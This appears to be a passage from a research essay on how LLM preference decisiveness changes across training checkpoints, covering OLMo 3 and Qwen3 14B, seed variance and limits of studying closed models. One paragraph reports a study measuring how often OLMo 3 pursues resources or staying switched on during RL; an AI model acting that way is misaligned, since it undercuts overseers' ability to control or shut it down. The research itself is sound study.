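The study covers three checkpoints of the Instruct version, which answers directly, and five of the Think version, which reasons first. At each checkpoint the researchers collected choices between pairs of items from a list of 500, fitted a Thurstonian model, and computed the average of $|2P-1|$, where $P$ is the fitted win probability. This average is twice the decisiveness used so far, and the researchers then multiply it by 100.

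The final Think model is about half as decisive as the final Instruct model (33.2 against 61.3), although it does better on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (70.2% against 66.3%). However, the researchers suspect that OLMo's chat format and thinking tokens distorted another of their tests on the Think models, and the same problem could have lowered this score. They show the earlier stages only in a chart, and nobody could tell a jump from a steady change with one training run and a few widely spaced checkpoints anyway. The two versions also aren't independent replications, because the developers trained Instruct starting from the Think model's SFT checkpoint (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

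Other experiments in the same study give more evidence of how fast decisiveness can change. The researchers trained Qwen3 14B to believe false claims, such as that Ed Sheeran won Olympic gold in the 100 metres. Its average decisiveness score over five claims fell from 65.3 to 30.6. The score was already down to 33.1 at checkpoints 25% to 38% of the way through training, so 93% of the loss came in roughly the first third. The learning rate fell linearly from its peak at the start, so that period had 44% to 61% of the summed learning rate, still well short of 93%. This is a fast change within a single model on a graded score. But it is a loss of decisiveness through narrow training rather than a gain through scale, and the published scores don't show whether it was abrupt within that first third.

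They also trained the base version of Qwen3 14B further on ordinary web text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. The resulting model scored 17.6 on average over two seeds, compared with 65.3 for the version that Qwen released. Models built from the same base can therefore differ by almost 48 points, so if a coherence plot jumps between two released models, a change in post-training is an obvious possible cause.

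Several other checkpoint studies measure something close to consistency, though not consistency itself. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) traced which values models express at each stage of training. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted models of risky choice to OLMo 3 checkpoints and found no systematic change from the DPO or RL stages.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) shows why intermediate checkpoints matter. It measures how often OLMo 3 pursues things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources or staying switched on, in 76 tasks. The rate was 25% after SFT, 38% after DPO, 46% at step 200 of RL and, calculated from the published counts, 12% at the end. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show a fall of 13 points and miss the rise before it. The peak may be partly luck, because the count was 35 tasks there and 26 and 29 at the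 nearest checkpoints on either side.

Repeating the training with other seeds would show how much of such a peak is luck. Zhao and colleagues found that runs that differ only in their seed can fall into two clusters, one successful and one unsuccessful. If the two are equally likely, three runs will all land in the same cluster a quarter of the time, and five runs about 6% of the time. The common practice of using the same seed number for every model size doesn't help because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the starting weights it produces have no meaningful relation between sizes.

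Outside researchers can't do any of this with closed models. Wang and colleagues list their lack of access to base models as a limitation, because it prevents them from testing which preferences come from pre-training and which from later stages. Developers sometimes sell successive versions of a model, but these are a poor substitute for checkpoints because they can differ in training data and method as well as in the amount of training.
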